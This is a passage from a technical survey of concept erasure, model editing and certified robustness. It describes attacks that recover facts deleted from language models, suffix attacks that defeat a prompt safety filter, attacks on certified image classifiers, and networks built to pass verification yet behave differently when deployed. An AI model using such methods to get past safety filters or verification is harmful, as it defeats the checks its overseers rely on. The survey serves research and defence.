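To stop every classifier, an edit must make the vectors statistically independent of the label. *Obliviator Reveals the Cost of Nonlinear Guardedness in Concept Erasure* (Akbari, Afshari and Boddeti, 2026) reports that most earlier methods fall short of this. On three datasets and two versions of BERT, nonlinear classifiers still scored 8 to 14 percentage points above chance after the best earlier method. The paper's method, Obliviator, has no closed-form solution. It trains a series of small networks to reduce a measure of dependence that is zero only under independence. It brought the strongest test classifier close to chance but also removed some information that other tasks needed, and this loss was worse when the training data was skewed.

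*Fundamental Limits of Perfect Concept Erasure* (2025) shows that if an edited vector contains no information about the label A, it can contain at most H(X|A) bits about the original vector X. H(X|A) is the uncertainty about X that remains once the label is known. In the four-text example, identifying a text takes two bits. The label accounts for one of them, so perfect erasure can keep at most one. Keeping only the sign of the second entry reaches this limit. The LEACE edit's four outputs are all different, so it keeps both bits, including the label. The proof assumes a finite set of possible vectors, and for some data no edit reaches the limit.

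*Principled Nonlinear Concept Erasure and Steering* (Simai, Ravfogel and Shaham, 2026) gives conditions under which a trained network would erase a label perfectly. An encoder turns x into a new vector, and a decoder rebuilds x from that vector and the label. If the decoder rebuilds x exactly and the new vector is independent of the label, no classifier can recover the label from it, and all other information remains. The theorem assumes that this other information is independent of the label. It also covers only networks that meet both conditions, which training on a finite dataset may not produce.

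Belrose and colleagues conjecture that no practical method can hide a label from all nonlinear classifiers without destroying other information, unless the developer knows in detail how the data arose. In the worst case, the vectors could contain the label in encrypted form, and a developer who couldn't find it would be unable to remove it selectively.

### Rewriting facts: ROME, MEMIT and AlphaEdit

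ROME, which Meng, Bau and colleagues (2022) introduced in *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT*, treats a weight matrix W in a middle layer as a lookup table. The matrix's input at the last token of a subject's name, such as "Space Needle", is the key k. Its output is the value, which later layers use to complete a sentence about the city with "Seattle". (These are not the keys and values of attention.) To move the Space Needle to Paris, ROME first uses gradient descent to find a value v that makes the model answer "Paris". It then uses a formula to change W so that W′k = v:

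W′ = W + (v − Wk)(C⁻¹k)ᵀ / (kᵀC⁻¹k)

The matrix C summarises the keys in a sample of Wikipedia text, and including it keeps the disturbance to other stored facts small.

ROME's formula gives LEACE's matrix P if W is the identity matrix, k is s, v is zero and C is Σ. The guarantees differ because s describes a whole distribution of texts, while k describes one subject. LEACE's guarantee covers texts from the distribution that were not individually listed, but it applies only to linear classifiers. ROME's equation holds only for the key k, however later layers process the output.

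Even the prompt the developer wants to change may not produce exactly this key, because words before the subject's name alter it. ROME therefore averages the keys from 50 random openings. For any other key k′, the output moves by a fraction kᵀC⁻¹k′ / kᵀC⁻¹k of the intended change, and the proof sets no lower limit on this fraction for a rephrased question. In GPT-2 XL, the edited matrix turns 6,400 numbers into 1,600, so if it has full rank, infinitely many keys still give the old output. As with RECE's embeddings, these keys matter only if some text produces one of them.

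*Mass-Editing Memory in a Transformer* (Meng, Sen Sharma and colleagues, 2022) introduced MEMIT, which edits thousands of facts at once and spreads the changes over several layers. As *A Unified Framework for Model Editing* (2024) explains, MEMIT replaces ROME's exact constraint with a least-squares fit, an approach that UCE carried over to image models. After 10,000 MEMIT edits, the six-billion-parameter model GPT-J gave the new answer to 96.7% of the edited prompts and 89.7% of paraphrases.

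*AlphaEdit* (Fang, Jiang and colleagues, 2024) adds a preservation constraint like the one in double projection and applies it to the keys of 100,000 facts from Wikipedia. As in SPEED, treating eigenvalues below a cut-off (here 0.01) as zero makes the preservation approximate, and a penalty on large changes generally leaves some error in fitting the new facts.

The benefit is large after many edits. After 2,000 edits to the 8-billion-parameter version of Llama 3, the model gave the new answer a higher probability than the original for 98.9% of edited prompts and 94.2% of rephrasings. With MEMIT, both figures were about 65%. But the score for leaving related facts intact fell from 89.5% before the edits to 67.9%. The preservation proof evidently did not cover many of the keys used in this test.

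### Recovering deleted facts in 2023

A developer can use the same formulas to delete a fact by replacing the answer with a meaningless word. Patil, Hase and Bansal (2023), in *Can Sensitive Information Be Deleted From LLMs?*, tested how well this works. Their attacker collects up to 20 candidate answers and succeeds if the deleted answer is among them. This is a reasonable standard for a secret such as a phone number, since an attacker can try 20 numbers.

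They took 587 facts that GPT-J knew, each with a one-token answer, and deleted them one at a time. Two white-box attacks converted the model's internal vectors at each layer into word probabilities. One collected the most likely words, and the other collected the words whose probability changed most between layers. A black-box attack used another model to rephrase the question, then sampled the edited model's answers to the new versions. The table gives the success rates in per cent.

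| Edit | Most likely words | Largest changes | Rephrasing |
|---|---|---|---|
| ROME, meaningless answer | 36.8 | 37.7 | 29.0 |
| MEMIT, meaningless answer | 67.1 | 72.6 | 49.3 |
| ROME, answer also hidden in earlier layers | 1.7 | 2.4 | 27.9 |
| ROME, paraphrases added to the list | 56.4 | 60.7 | 29.3 |

Some of these successes may be lucky guesses, because 20 candidates cover many of the plausible answers to a question about a country or a language. But with a single guess, the attack based on the largest changes succeeded 18% of the time. On a second dataset, the attack based on the most likely words recovered 89% of the facts that MEMIT had deleted.

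The edit in the third row makes the word probabilities at each layer as even as possible. It nearly stopped both white-box attacks but did not help against rephrasing. Adding paraphrases to the edit helped only when the attacker used exactly the same ones. A more aggressive edit made rephrasing less successful, but it cut accuracy on related facts by 27.8 percentage points. Patil and colleagues found no defence that worked against every attack.

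### Recovery in 2025 and 2026

Later researchers tried to undo edits by changing the weights again. A ROME edit adds a rank-one matrix, and *Tracing and Reversing Edits in LLMs* (2025) uses this pattern to identify the edited layer. In *One Mask to Rule Them All* (2026), Holmov, Youssef and colleagues trained a single mask that sets between 4.5% and 15.3% of an edited matrix's weights to zero. Across ROME and MEMIT edits to three models, the mask made the model prefer the original answer for 68% to 82% of edited facts not used to train it, compared with at most 7.2% before masking.

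Holmov and colleagues conclude that the edits suppress old facts without overwriting them. They traced the suppression to later attention layers, which respond too strongly to the edited signal. The mask only deletes weights and was not trained on the test facts, so the old answers must come largely from what the edited model still contains. *Selective Knowledge Edit Reversal via Gated Singular Vector Shrinkage* (2026) extends this kind of reversal to AlphaEdit.

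In *The Truth Beneath the Tokens*, Baser, Yeo and colleagues (2026) instead left the edited weights alone and put 16 learned vectors in front of each question. They trained these vectors on 1,000 edited facts and tested them on 1,000 others. Across three models and five editing methods, the edited model's top answer matched the unedited model's for 80% of the test facts. For AlphaEdit, the rate was between 80% and 85%, so its preservation constraint did not make the old facts harder to recover.

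They also searched for an opening made of ordinary text. It recovered 49% of the facts on average, and between 43% and 52% after AlphaEdit. The search requires the edited weights and the original answers to many edited facts, but once the text is found, anyone can use it.

Part of the effect may be a general improvement in recall, because the learned vectors also raised unedited models' share of correct answers from 35.8% to 55.1%. The models had 1.5 to 8 billion parameters, so the rates may differ for the much larger models that companies now offer.

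Baser and colleagues also describe earlier work in which they recovered old answers by splitting the question's words into different tokens, without changing the wording. ROME computes its key from one way of splitting the subject's name, so splitting the listed name differently can produce an unlisted key.

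## Randomized smoothing and erase-and-check: guarantees that cover unlisted inputs

Closed-form edits leave unlisted inputs open to attack. Image classifiers had a similar weakness, and from about 2017 researchers developed proofs that cover untested inputs. Randomized smoothing guarantees that no sufficiently small change to an image alters its label. Erase-and-check, a later method for language models, guarantees that a short addition to a harmful prompt cannot hide it from a filter. Both guarantees rest on a finite number of checks.

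### Defences that kept failing

The standard attack on an image classifier changes the pixel values so slightly that a person sees the same picture, but the classifier gives it a different label. The attacker usually finds the change by following the gradient, which shows how each pixel affects the classifier's error.

*Lipschitz Thinking* (Brau, Piras and colleagues, 2026) describes a recurring pattern in the early defences: researchers showed that a new defence stopped the known attacks, and then a stronger or better-tuned attack weakened it. *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (Athalye, Carlini and Wagner, 2018) examined nine defences from ICLR 2018 whose developers claimed protection even against an attacker with full access to the model.

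Seven of the nine defences worked mainly by making the gradient useless. Some cleaned the picture with a step that has no usable derivative, and others changed it at random. An attacker can get around the cleaning step by computing the gradient as if the step did nothing, because a cleaned picture looks much like the original. To get around random changes, the attacker averages the gradient over many of them. Athalye and colleagues defeated six of the seven defences completely and one partially, while keeping their changes within the limits each defence's developers had set.

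Adversarial training, which adds attacked pictures to the training data, did not depend on this effect. A classifier trained this way still labelled 47% of attacked pictures correctly on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes. However, that figure only measures accuracy against particular attacks. *On the Effectiveness of Interval Bound Propagation for Training Verifiably Robust Models* (Gowal, Dvijotham and colleagues, 2018) describes a classifier that recognised a handwritten eight despite an attack with 200 gradient steps and ten random restarts. An exhaustive search found a change of the permitted size that made the classifier label the eight as a two.

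In *Provable Defenses against Adversarial Examples via the Convex Outer Adversarial Polytope*, Wong and Kolter (2017) called this history an "arms race" and argued that a classifier needs a guarantee that holds even if the attacker knows everything about the classifier. Athalye and colleagues excluded defences with provable claims from their study.

### Bounding everything the network could output

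One way to get such a guarantee is to use interval bounds, which start with a range of permitted values for each pixel and calculate the range of each neuron, layer by layer. If a layer computes x₁ − x₂ and both inputs lie within 0.1 of 0.5, the result lies within 0.2 of zero. In general, a layer Wx + b turns a range with centre μ and half-width r into one with centre Wμ + b and half-width |W|r, where |W| contains the absolute values of the weights. If the lowest possible score for the correct label is above the highest possible score for every other label, no permitted change can alter the label.

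Interval bounds are often too wide because they don't account for how neurons' values depend on each other. If the next layer adds x₁ − x₂ to x₂ − x₁, the true sum is always zero, but the calculated range runs from −0.4 to 0.4. Wong and Kolter's convex relaxation keeps the linear relationships and loosens only the ReLU functions, replacing each function's bent line with a triangle that contains it. A linear program then finds the worst outcome in this enlarged set. If that outcome leaves the label unchanged, no permitted picture can change it. Otherwise the result is inconclusive, because the worst outcome may be one that no permitted picture produces.

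Wong and Kolter trained a classifier for handwritten digits with a proven error of at most 5.8% when an attacker may change every pixel by up to a tenth of its range. Photographs were much harder to certify. Gowal and colleagues used interval bounds on a reduced version of ImageNet, which has photographs in 1,000 classes. They certified correct labels for only about 6% of the test images, even with changes limited to one grey level out of 255.

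Other researchers limit how much a network can magnify a change in its input. A network has Lipschitz constant L if its output never moves more than L times as far as its input. If the winning label's score leads the runner-up's by m, the label stays the same for any input within a Euclidean distance of m / (√2 L). Multiplying the layers' constants gives a valid L for the whole network, but it is usually much larger than necessary.

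The earlier bound ‖W′‖‖e‖ is a Lipschitz bound for a single matrix, where e is the difference between a paraphrase's embedding and a listed one. Extending it to the finished image would require a Lipschitz constant for every later layer. But Brau and colleagues explain that standard attention layers have no finite constant that holds for all inputs, and Stable Diffusion uses attention in both the text encoder and the U-Net.

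### Randomized smoothing

Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019), in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*, treat the original classifier f as a black box and build a new classifier g from it. To label a picture x, g adds random noise to many copies of x, runs f on each, and returns the most common label. The noise in each pixel value follows a normal distribution with standard deviation σ.

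Suppose that f gives the winning label to noisy copies of x with a probability of at least p, where p is greater than one half. Then g gives the same label to every picture within a distance

R = σ Φ⁻¹(p)

of x. Here Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of the cumulative normal distribution. Since 99% of a standard normal distribution lies below 2.33, Φ⁻¹(0.99) is about 2.33. With σ = 0.5 and p = 0.99, R is therefore about 1.16.

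To prove the guarantee, we find the classifier that would be worst for the defender. An attacker who moves the picture x by δ also moves the cloud of noisy copies by δ. We know only that f gives the winning label to a share p of the old cloud, and we want the smallest share of the new cloud that could get the same label. That share is smallest when the winning label covers the points that are most common in the old cloud relative to the new one. For two normal distributions of the same width, these are the points furthest in the direction opposite δ. The worst classifier therefore has a flat boundary at right angles to δ, at a distance of σΦ⁻¹(p) from x.

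After the move, the winning label's share under this classifier is

Φ(Φ⁻¹(p) − ‖δ‖/σ)

In the example, a move of 0.5 lowers the share from 99% to 91%, a move of 1 lowers it to 63%, and a move of 1.16 lowers it to one half. The winning label therefore keeps its majority for any move shorter than 1.16. Every other classifier with the same p keeps at least these shares, including a neural network whose inner workings are unknown.

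Earlier researchers had proved smaller radii for the same method. Cohen and colleagues also proved that no one can certify a larger radius than theirs from p alone, because the flat-boundary classifier is consistent with p and changes its label just beyond R. *Position* (2025), which argues that certified robustness does not yet imply security, reports that worst-case bounds of this type have performed best among smoothing certificates.

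### From votes to a certificate

Nobody can calculate p exactly for a neural network, so the software estimates it. It first classifies 100 noisy copies of the input to guess the most common label, then classifies 100,000 new copies to count how often that label appears. A standard statistical formula turns the count into a lower bound on p that is correct with 99.9% confidence. If about 99,100 of the 100,000 copies get that label, the bound is about 0.99. If the bound is one half or lower, the software issues no certificate.

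The number of copies also limits the radius. Even if all 100,000 agree, the bound on p is 0.99993, which gives a radius of about 3.8σ. More noise raises this maximum but makes the pictures harder to recognise. In 2019, computing the certificate took 110 seconds per ImageNet photograph, while a prediction without a certificate needed only 100 copies and 0.15 seconds.

### The size of the certified region

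A colour picture of 224 by 224 pixels contains 150,528 values. If each value runs from 0 to 1, a change of length 1.16 spread evenly over all the values alters each by about 0.003, which is less than one grey level out of 255. The attacker can also concentrate the change, and a length of 1 is enough to alter one value by its full range or 100 values by about 25 grey levels each.

The noise is far larger than the changes it protects against. With σ = 0.5, its typical length over the whole picture is about 194, or 167 times the certified radius. Cohen and colleagues suggest that the noise masks the attacker's small change.

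The certified region contains more pictures than anyone could test, but it is defined by distance rather than meaning. Shifting a detailed photograph sideways by one pixel usually moves it much further than 1.16, although a person would hardly notice. The certificate also guarantees only that the classifier's answer is stable. Brau and colleagues point out that if a classifier is confidently wrong about a picture, the certificate proves that it stays wrong for all nearby pictures.

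### Certified accuracy in 2025 and 2026

Researchers compare these methods by certified accuracy, the share of test images that a classifier labels correctly and certifies out to a given radius. *Adversarial Detection for Pre-trained Classifiers via Lipschitz-Margin Analysis with Certification* (2026) lists smoothing and Lipschitz networks as the leading approaches for the distance used here.

Smoothing has improved mainly because the classifiers have become better at handling noise. In diffusion-denoised smoothing, a diffusion model removes the noise from each copy before an ordinary classifier labels it. *Dual Randomized Smoothing* (Sun, Mao and Vechev, 2025) tests this method and a new one that chooses a noise level for each picture. The theorem still holds if the noise level is constant throughout the certified region, and a second smoothed classifier certifies that it is. The proofs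 are also available in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step.

*Robustifying Diffusion-Denoised Smoothing Against Covariate Shift* (2025) reports the highest certified accuracy on ImageNet in the table below at radii up to 1.5. *LipNeXt* (Hu, Hu and Fredrikson, 2026) reports the best deterministic result, using a Lipschitz network with two billion parameters. The network certifies an image in a single pass, and its certificates have no chance of statistical error. The table gives accuracy in per cent, and its rows come from different papers, so small differences between them mean little.

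| Method | Radius 0.5 | Radius 1 | Radius 1.5 | Radius 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Smoothing in 2019, best noise level for each radius | 49 | 37 | – | 19 |
| Diffusion-denoised smoothing, σ = 0.5 | 64.4 | 52.4 | 34.8 | 0 |
| Diffusion-denoised smoothing, σ = 1 | 47.8 | 37.4 | 29.4 | 24.0 |
| Dual smoothing | 60.6 | 48.0 | 33.6 | 17.0 |
| *Robustifying Diffusion-Denoised Smoothing* | 74 | 64 | 56 | 0 |
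| LipNeXt | – | 22.4 | – | – |

The result for diffusion-denoised smoothing with σ = 0.5 is zero because Sun and colleagues used 10,000 noisy copies, and with that many the method cannot certify a radius beyond about 3.2σ, or 1.6 in this case.

The deterministic certificates give stronger guarantees over smaller regions. At a radius of 0.14, which many papers on Lipschitz networks use, LipNeXt certified 41.2% of ImageNet images. With extra synthetic training images, Hu and colleagues certified 81.7% of CIFAR-10 images at that radius and 55.8% at 0.42. Even the best smoothing result leaves about a quarter of ImageNet images without a correct, certified label at a radius of 0.5.

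### Erase-and-check

Distance is a poor measure for prompts because an attacker who wants a language model to answer a harmful request doesn't need to hide the change from a human reader, and may add a string of nonsense longer than the request. *Certifying LLM Safety against Adversarial Prompting* (Kumar, Agarwal and colleagues, 2023) therefore defines the certified region by the number of added tokens.

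Erase-and-check is a procedure that uses a safety filter, a program that labels a prompt harmful or harmless. The procedure runs the filter on the full prompt, then on the prompt without its last token, without its last two, and so on up to d tokens. If the filter labels any of these versions harmful, the procedure rejects the prompt.

Suppose an attacker adds a suffix of at most d tokens to P, a harmful prompt that the filter recognises. When the procedure has erased exactly as many tokens as the attacker added, the remaining text is P. The filter labels P harmful, so the procedure rejects the prompt whatever the suffix was. With a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens, there are about 10⁹⁰ possible suffixes of 20 tokens, and 21 checks cover all of them.

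An attacker may also place the added tokens elsewhere. In insertion mode, the attacker adds one block anywhere in the prompt, so the procedure erases every possible block of up to d tokens. In infusion mode, the attacker scatters single tokens, so the procedure erases every possible subset of up to d tokens. The proof stays the same, because one of the erased versions is always P. The table lists the number of checks for a submitted prompt of n tokens. The example uses d = 20 and n = 36, for a 16-token request with 20 added tokens.

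| Mode | Number of checks | In the example |
|---|---|---|
| Suffix | d + 1 | 21 |
| Insertion | About nd when d is much smaller than n | 531 |
| Infusion | Grows as nᵈ when d is much smaller than n | About 55 billion |

If the attacker may insert k separate blocks, the number of checks grows as (nd)ᵏ. With a small, fast filter, Kumar and colleagues needed 0.3 seconds per prompt to check insertions of up to 30 tokens, but 28 seconds to check infusions of up to six tokens.

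Checking only a random 30% of the shortened prompts in suffix mode caught more than 90% of the attack prompts from one algorithm. This method has no guarantee, because the random sample may leave out the one version that equals P.

### What the guarantee inherits from the filter

The theorem guarantees that, for any set of harmful prompts and any addition of at most d tokens to each, the procedure's detection rate is at least the filter's rate on the original prompts. Any harmful prompts that the filter misses therefore lower the guaranteed rate.

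Kumar and colleagues built one filter by prompting the language model Llama 2 and another by training DistilBERT, a small text classifier. Llama 2 detected 92% of 520 harmful prompts, so its certified rate is also 92%. The theorem gives no guarantee for the other 8%, and an attacker may not need to add anything to those prompts. DistilBERT detected all 120 harmful test prompts, but at 95% confidence its miss rate on similar prompts could still be as high as about 2.5%, and prompts from another source may be harder to detect.

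The protection is still valuable. The erasing procedure prevents any suffix of up to d tokens from hiding a prompt that the filter recognises in its original form. Without it, a suffix-search attack reduced DistilBERT's detection rate from 100% to zero by adding 12 tokens.

The guarantee does not hold when the attacker rewrites the request instead of adding to it. As *Breaking the Assumptions* (2026) notes, the theorem does not apply if no erased version of the input matches a clean harmful prompt.

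Erase-and-check gives no certificate for harmless prompts. Kumar and colleagues reason that nobody gains by making a harmless prompt look harmful. But each additional check adds a chance of a false alarm. If a filter wrongly rejected each version of a prompt with an independent probability of 1%, 21 checks would reject 19% of harmless prompts and 531 checks would reject almost all of them. In practice the errors are not independent. In suffix mode, both filters accepted at least 97% of harmless prompts. DistilBERT also stayed above 98% in insertion mode, probably because its training data included shortened versions of harmless prompts. Llama 2's accuracy fell faster as the number of checks grew.

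The one-sided rule also lets erase-and-check certify longer additions than smoothing could, because it needs only one shortened prompt to be flagged as harmful. A smoothing version would take a majority vote over the shortened prompts. Those that still contain part of the suffix could all pass as harmless, so a vote could never certify a suffix longer than d/2.

Both methods assume that the defender runs the procedure. That assumption fits a company that runs a language model on its own servers, or an image classifier whose operator wants the right label and whose attacker supplies only the picture. If the weights are public, users can skip either procedure, just as they can disable a safety checker.

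### From checked inputs to unchecked ones

Both methods rely on a proved relationship between the inputs the software checks and those it doesn't. Smoothing adds normally distributed noise, so the noisy copies of two nearby pictures overlap enough that the votes for one picture limit the votes for the other. Erase-and-check relies on the fact that deleting tokens undoes adding them. Neither proof requires knowledge of the network's inner workings, because the defender creates the relationship by adding noise or erasing tokens.

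Linearity is the only relationship that extends a closed-form edit's equations to unlisted inputs. It covers linear combinations of the listed embeddings, but not the part of a paraphrase's embedding that lies outside their span.

To certify images, the developer would also have to prove where the embeddings of all prompts for the target lie and bound how much the image can change when the keys and values change. Neither result follows from the edit's equations. Smoothing doesn't need this bound because it certifies a single label, which the software can count over thousands of noisy copies of the input, whereas a closed-form edit involves no such count.

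No argument of this kind could cover every embedding if the edit is invertible, because the inverse always gives an embedding that restores the target's old output. In the two-dimensional example from the discussion of RECE, that embedding lies 1.49 away from the listed one. A certificate that rules out the old output around the listed embedding must therefore have a radius below 1.49, unless it considers only embeddings that the text encoder can produce.

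## Attacks that got past certified defences without disproving them

Attackers have beaten classifiers certified by randomized smoothing, although the theorem behind it is still correct. Some changed a picture by more than the certificate covers, some used the certificates to plan the attack, and others exploited the difference between a proof's exact arithmetic and a computer's rounded arithmetic. Closed-form edits share these weaknesses to different degrees.

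### Large changes that still earn a certificate

A certificate of radius R guarantees that every picture within distance R of the one the classifier received gets the same label. An operator might conclude from this that nobody has tampered with the picture. *Is Certifying ℓp Robustness Still Worthwhile?* (Mangal, Leino and colleagues, 2023) proves something close to this, that an attacker who changes a picture by at most R cannot have changed its label, because the original lies within R of the picture received.

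The Shadow Attack, which Ghiasi, Shafahi and Goldstein (2020) presented in *Breaking certified defenses*, makes changes longer than R. It looks for a change δ that is large as a distance but looks like ordinary shading to a person. The attack maximises

L(x + δ) − λ₁C(δ) − λ₂TV(δ) − λ₃D(δ)

Here L is high when the classifier confidently gives a chosen wrong label. C measures the average change in each colour channel, TV measures how much the changes differ between neighbouring pixels, and D measures how much they differ between red, green and blue. The penalties therefore favour smooth patches of light and dark with little change in colour. A simpler version applies the same pattern to all three channels, which makes D zero.

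An ordinary attack can stop as soon as the label flips, which leaves the picture close to the boundary between two classes, where it gets a small certificate or none. The Shadow Attack averages L over 400 noisy copies of the picture, like those smoothing uses for its vote. This pushes the picture far enough into the wrong class that nearly all the copies get the same wrong label. In one example, the smoothed classifier labelled a black swan as a hook and issued a certificate with a large radius.

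The table gives the average certified radius for natural pictures, and for attacked pictures with a wrong label.

| Dataset | Noise level σ | Natural pictures | Attacked pictures |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 0.12 | 0.14 | 0.22 |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.25 | 0.30 | 0.35 |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.50 | 0.47 | 0.65 |
| CIFAR-10 | 1.00 | 0.78 | 0.85 |
| ImageNet | 0.25 | 0.30 | 0.31 |
| ImageNet | 0.50 | 0.61 | 0.38 |
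| ImageNet | 1.00 | 1.04 | 0.64 |

On CIFAR-10, the attacked pictures had larger certified radii than the natural ones at every noise level. On ImageNet, their radii were clearly smaller at the two higher noise levels, although the paper's text describes them as larger on average. The attack may have been weaker there because the researchers tried only ten of the 999 possible wrong labels, to save computing time. An operator who rejected ImageNet pictures with small radii would also reject many natural ones, because the two groups' radii overlap so much.

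The attack also worked on CROWN-IBP, a training method that certifies with interval bounds. Eight large CIFAR-10 models were tested with certificates covering changes of up to 8 grey levels per pixel. On average, they correctly labelled and certified 29% of natural pictures, but wrongly labelled and certified 33% of attacked ones. Ghiasi and colleagues stress that the certificates are still technically correct, since the nearby pictures all get the same wrong label.

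Leaving the certified region is much easier with a closed-form edit, because that region is only a list of embeddings and any other wording falls outside it. The Shadow Attack must also keep its images natural-looking to deceive whoever relies on the label, but someone trying to generate an erased concept has nobody to deceive and can type nonsense. The edit's equations still hold during such an attack, as they did when Concept Inversion recovered images of French horns from a UCE-edited model.

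An edited model does not come with a certificate for each prompt, so an attacker cannot forge one. The risk is that people will assume the developer's report of zero residuals also covers prompts that were never on the list.

### Certificates as a guide for the attacker

An attacker can use a published certified radius to rule out changes that are too small to succeed. *Et Tu Certifications* (Cullen, Liu and colleagues, 2024) describes an attack that does this, which finds smaller successful changes than competing attacks and usually finds them faster.

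If a picture has a certified radius of 0.5, no picture within that distance of it has a different label. The attacker therefore starts with a step slightly longer than 0.5, in the direction that most reduces the classifier's preference for the current label. Each new picture has its own radius, which sets the length of the next step.

Suppose the search finds a wrongly labelled picture at a distance of 1.2 from the original, with a certified radius of 0.3. Every picture within 0.3 of it has the same wrong label, so the attacker can move almost 0.3 back towards the original and keep that label. Repeating this makes the change smaller and harder to notice.

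The table compares this attack with PGD, a standard attack that follows the gradient without using certificates. Both targeted smoothed classifiers with σ = 0.5. The size is the median over successful attacks.

| Dataset | Success, certificate-aware (%) | Success, PGD (%) | Size, certificate-aware | Size, PGD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST (handwritten digits) | 90 | 91 | 2.02 | 2.17 |
| CIFAR-10 | 91 | 92 | 0.83 | 0.92 |
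| ImageNet | 63 | 82 | 1.14 | 2.05 |

The improvement is about a tenth on the two easier datasets. The larger improvement on ImageNet is hard to interpret, because the certificate-aware attack succeeded less often and may have failed on the pictures that needed the largest changes. That attack was also faster on ImageNet, taking 4.5 seconds per picture compared with 51.

None of these attacks disproves a certificate, since the final image always lies outside the original image's certified region. Cullen and colleagues nevertheless advise operators to keep certificates confidential. Operators should also withhold the class probabilities, because anyone who knows these and σ can calculate the certified radius. Secrecy is impossible for a model with public weights, because attackers can run the certification themselves.

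For a closed-form edit, the corresponding information is the list of concepts and the formula's settings. These reveal more than a radius, which only limits the search, because they are enough to calculate an embedding that undoes an invertible edit.

Keeping the list of targets secret does not help if the original weights are public. ErasePro's edit for a single target changes every row of a matrix by a multiple of the target's embedding, so anyone can find the embedding's direction by subtracting the original weights from the edited ones. Secrecy helps more when a company releases only the edited weights, but an attacker can still guess targets from published rules, such as a ban on nudity.

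The second half of the attack moves the picture back towards the original to avoid detection. This has little use against an edit, because a user with a private copy of the model does not need to stay close to a listed embedding.

### Exact proofs and rounded arithmetic

Proofs about neural networks usually assume exact arithmetic on real numbers, but computers keep only a limited number of digits. *No Soundness in the Real World* (Szász, Bánhelyi and Jelasity, 2025) gives the example of 2²⁴ + 1 − 2²⁴, which equals 0 in single precision and 1 in double precision. The result can also depend on the order of the operations, which graphics cards may change from one run to the next. A proof that assumes exact arithmetic therefore may not hold for the network as it runs on a computer.

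Jia and Rinard (2020), in *Exploiting Verified Neural Networks via Floating Point Numerical Error*, showed that an attacker can exploit rounding errors. They attacked networks checked by MIPVerify, a program meant to either prove that no permitted change alters a picture's label or find one that does. They darkened a photograph until MIPVerify could only just certify it, then searched for the permitted picture closest to changing the label. Tiny random changes to that picture were sometimes enough for rounding errors to flip the label. They tried this on 32 pictures from each of two datasets, with five ways of running the network, and succeeded in 82 of the 320 cases.

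Jin, Ohrimenko and Rubinstein (2022), in *Getting a-Round Guarantees*, attacked pictures without darkening them first. They also tested the simplest case, a linear classifier that labels x by the sign of wᵀx + b. Its certified radius is exactly |wᵀx + b| / ‖w‖, so an attack inside that radius should never succeed. On random linear classifiers with enough input dimensions, such attacks succeeded about half the time when ordinary software measured the size of the change, and about 5% of the time when a strict upper bound on that size was used instead.

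These attacks can work with minute errors because, when an image lies exactly on a classifier's decision boundary, an error in the thirteenth decimal place can decide its label. The practical danger is small when the certificate is false only in a thin strip at the edge of the region it covers.

Murray (2026), in *Lipschitz-Based Robustness Certification Under Floating-Point Execution*, measured how small these failures are for three ordinary image classifiers. The certifier had a computer-checked proof and calculated with exact fractions, so only the network rounded. The search found false certificates at radii of about 0.0004 to 0.009 in half precision, but only at 0.00000004 to 0.000002 in single precision. At the standard radii, such as 0.3 for the handwritten digits, the search found no false certificate for any unaltered test picture.

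The result changed when the attacker could choose the weights. Murray added a million to every neuron in the last hidden layer of the digit classifier and made the next layer subtract the effect. In exact arithmetic the two steps almost cancel, but in single precision the large numbers make the rounding errors about a million times bigger. Accuracy fell only from 98.40% to 98.33%, and the certifier still approved 9,549 of the 10,000 test pictures. For 24 of these, Murray found another picture within the certified distance that got a different label. The same attack refuted 370 certificates, or 7.9%, on CIFAR-10.

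Randomized smoothing can fail by a much wider margin if someone designs the classifier to make it fail. Voráček and Hein (2022), in *Sound Randomized Smoothing in Floating-Point Arithmetics*, used a one-pixel classifier that subtracts *a* = 210/255 from its input, adds it back and checks whether the number has changed. A number produced by adding noise to *a* usually passes this test, because rounding has already removed the digits that the test would remove. The classifier therefore gives label 1 to nearly every noisy copy of *a*, and smoothing certifies a radius of 1.26. A black pixel is 0.82 away, within that radius, but only 46% of its noisy copies pass, so the smoothed classifier gives it label 0.

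Voráček and Hein compare the possible abuse to the diesel scandal, in which carmakers built vehicles that recognised a laboratory test. A company could similarly build a classifier that earns false certificates on a known test set. Szász and colleagues go further by hiding behaviour that depends on the precision or order of the calculations, so a network can pass verification and give different answers on the machine where it is deployed. This attack misled every verifier they tested.

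Shrinking the certified radius slightly does not reliably prevent these attacks. An attacker who chooses the weights can scale up the rounding errors, and Jin and colleagues could construct linear classifiers that fail even at a radius 0.1 smaller than the computed one. A sound method has to calculate how large the errors can get. When Jin and colleagues replaced each number in the radius formula with a range that contained the true value, attacks on random linear classifiers stopped succeeding. Murray's check bounds the network's rounding error over the whole certified region, and on most of the models it certified nearly as many pictures as before. Voráček and Hein's sound version of smoothing needs almost no extra computation for ordinary pictures, and its certificates hardly differed from the usual ones on the classifiers they tested.

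### Rounding a weight edit

Image models are often run in half precision, which keeps 11 significant binary digits, so rounding changes a weight of ordinary size by at most about 0.05%. An alignment residual that is zero in theory will usually be slightly above zero in the stored model, but far below the 9% in the earlier UCE example.

The error can become serious when the formula inverts a nearly singular matrix, because the new weights may then be large numbers that have to cancel. Take one row of an edited matrix and two almost parallel target embeddings, (1, 1) and (1, 1.001). Suppose the row should output 0.3 for the first and 1.3 for the second. The only exact solution is

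(−999.7, 1000)

Numbers of this size are 0.5 apart in half precision, so the computer stores −999.7 as −999.5. The outputs become 0.5 and 1.5, and the first is two thirds larger than it should be, although the algebra was correct. In single precision, the error would be less than 0.0001.

The inversion can also magnify rounding errors before storage. As a rule of thumb, the relative error can reach the format's rounding error times the matrix's condition number, which here is the ratio of the largest eigenvalue to the smallest. If ErasePro edits two targets of length 1 with a cosine similarity of 0.99, the eigenvalues of XᵀX are 1.99 and 0.01, so the condition number is 199. The error could then reach about 10% in half precision but only 0.001% in single precision. A developer should therefore do the calculation in single or double precision and round only at the end.

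UCE's basis terms give it some protection by keeping every eigenvalue of the inverted matrix at λ or above. This fits Orgad and colleagues' observation that the formula became unstable when λ was very small. Double projection has no such lower bound. Its change to the weights is proportional to 1/‖r‖, where r is the part of the target outside the preserved space. If r has 1% of the target's length, the change is a hundred times as large as it would be for a target orthogonal to every preserved concept. This is most likely to affect developers who protect many similar concepts.

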